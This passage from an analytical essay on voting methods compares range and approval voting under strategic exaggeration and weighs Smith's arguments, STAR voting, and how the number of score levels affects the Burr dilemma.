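In the rows where the second choice is worth 4, a strategic minority can defeat an honest majority under range voting but not under approval voting. If B's supporters exaggerate, A, who also has the higher total utility, wins only under approval voting. Range voting therefore does not dominate approval voting, because it does worse in some elections. But approval voting protects the majority only because its voters happen not to approve B. When the second choice is worth 6, they do approve B, and strategic voters win under both systems.

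Smith replies that strategic voters are a problem only if one side has more of them. If equal shares of both camps exaggerate in the first case, A still wins. About a quarter of the ballots in the 2004 exit poll were all-or-nothing. If a quarter of A's supporters exaggerate, B needs nearly two-thirds of B's own supporters to do so to win. The poll found no difference in strategy between Bush and Kerry supporters, but it had only 122 ballots and nothing was at stake, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap. A well-organized campaign might also create a gap by telling its supporters how to vote.

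Smith also objects to forcing all voters to exaggerate to protect the honest ones. By that logic, voting for small parties should be banned under plurality, since people who do so lose influence too. This is a good reply to the claim that range voting is unfair to honest voters, because those voters choose their own ballots. It doesn't address concerns about who wins, since the majority in the example loses whether or not its voters chose freely.

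In Smith's strongest example, an election has 20 candidates, and everyone agrees that seven are good and 13 are bad. If all approval voters mark the seven good candidates, those seven tie, and a random tie-break elects the fourth-best on average. With range ballots, the best would win even if only 5% of voters scored honestly. But real voters don't all draw the line in the same place, and polls would also help. If voters expect the fourth-best to win and the fifth-best to come second, then under the leader rule they mark only the best four. Further polls would narrow the field to the best. Range voting doesn't need polls to elect the best, which matters most in crowded elections where nobody knows who is ahead.

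Another objection is that voters may not mean the same thing by a score. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) argues that adding scores makes sense only if they do, and quotes the view that without a common language only the order of a judge's grades is meaningful. One warning sign that voters lack a common language is that they concentrate on a few scores whatever the options are.

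Smith answers that the three peaks in the French scores prove that voters find the numbers meaningful. The peaks could equally appear because voters simply favour certain numbers. They show that French voters used the scale in similar ways, but not that two voters who gave a candidate the same score liked that candidate equally. Approval marks have no agreed meaning either, as Frank and Peters point out, so this objection gives little reason to prefer approval voting to range voting, though it does support systems that use only the order of preferences.

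The last premise is that the gain from more expressive ballots is worth the added complexity. In Smith's simulations the gain was large for honest voters, but in the German survey data range voting elected the best candidate only a tenth of a percentage point more often than approval voting. Those elections had only three candidates, and extra detail helps least in such small fields. The increase in spoiled ballots also looks small, judging by Maloy and Ward's graded ballots.

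The effect of a more expressive ballot on adoption is harder to judge. Smith thinks it is easier to win support for range voting because everyone has rated something from 0 to 10, though cities have adopted approval voting instead. But IRV is more complex than either and has spread much further, so organized campaigning probably matters more than simplicity.

### STAR and short scales as compromises

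STAR voting keeps the score ballot and uses a runoff to limit the reward for exaggeration. In the earlier example of 55 and 45 voters, a second choice worth 4 gets 2 points on a 0 to 5 scale. If B's supporters give A 0, B leads the scoring round by 335 to 275. Both candidates still reach the runoff, where A wins by 55 to 45.

STAR's runoff gives honest voters their full weight as long as they score the two finalists differently. But precincts must report more totals, and a losing candidate can change the result by reaching the runoff. STAR also elects the majority's choice among the finalists, so it gives up some of range voting's ability to favour a candidate whom a minority strongly prefers.

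A three-level ballot stays closer to approval voting. *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) describes a version with "approve", "no opinion" and "disapprove", worth 1, 0 and −1. With five candidates, voters can fill it in 243 ways, so it can carry about eight bits of information. Voters can distinguish candidates they dislike from ones they don't know, as the voter facing 78 names wanted to do.

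Three levels are too few for the Burr dilemma, however. With 28 supporters of A1, 27 of A2 and 45 of B, allied voters who want to show a preference on a 0 to 2 scale have to give their ally 1, and B wins with 90 points to A1's 83 and A2's 82. On a 0 to 3 scale they can give their ally 2, and A1 wins with 138 points to A2's 137 and B's 135. On a 0 to 5 scale, giving their ally 4 produces 248 points for A1, 247 for A2 and 225 for B. A scale with four to six levels can therefore let allied voters show a preference and still defeat B, and a scale of 0 to 99 adds little except finer differences between the allies.
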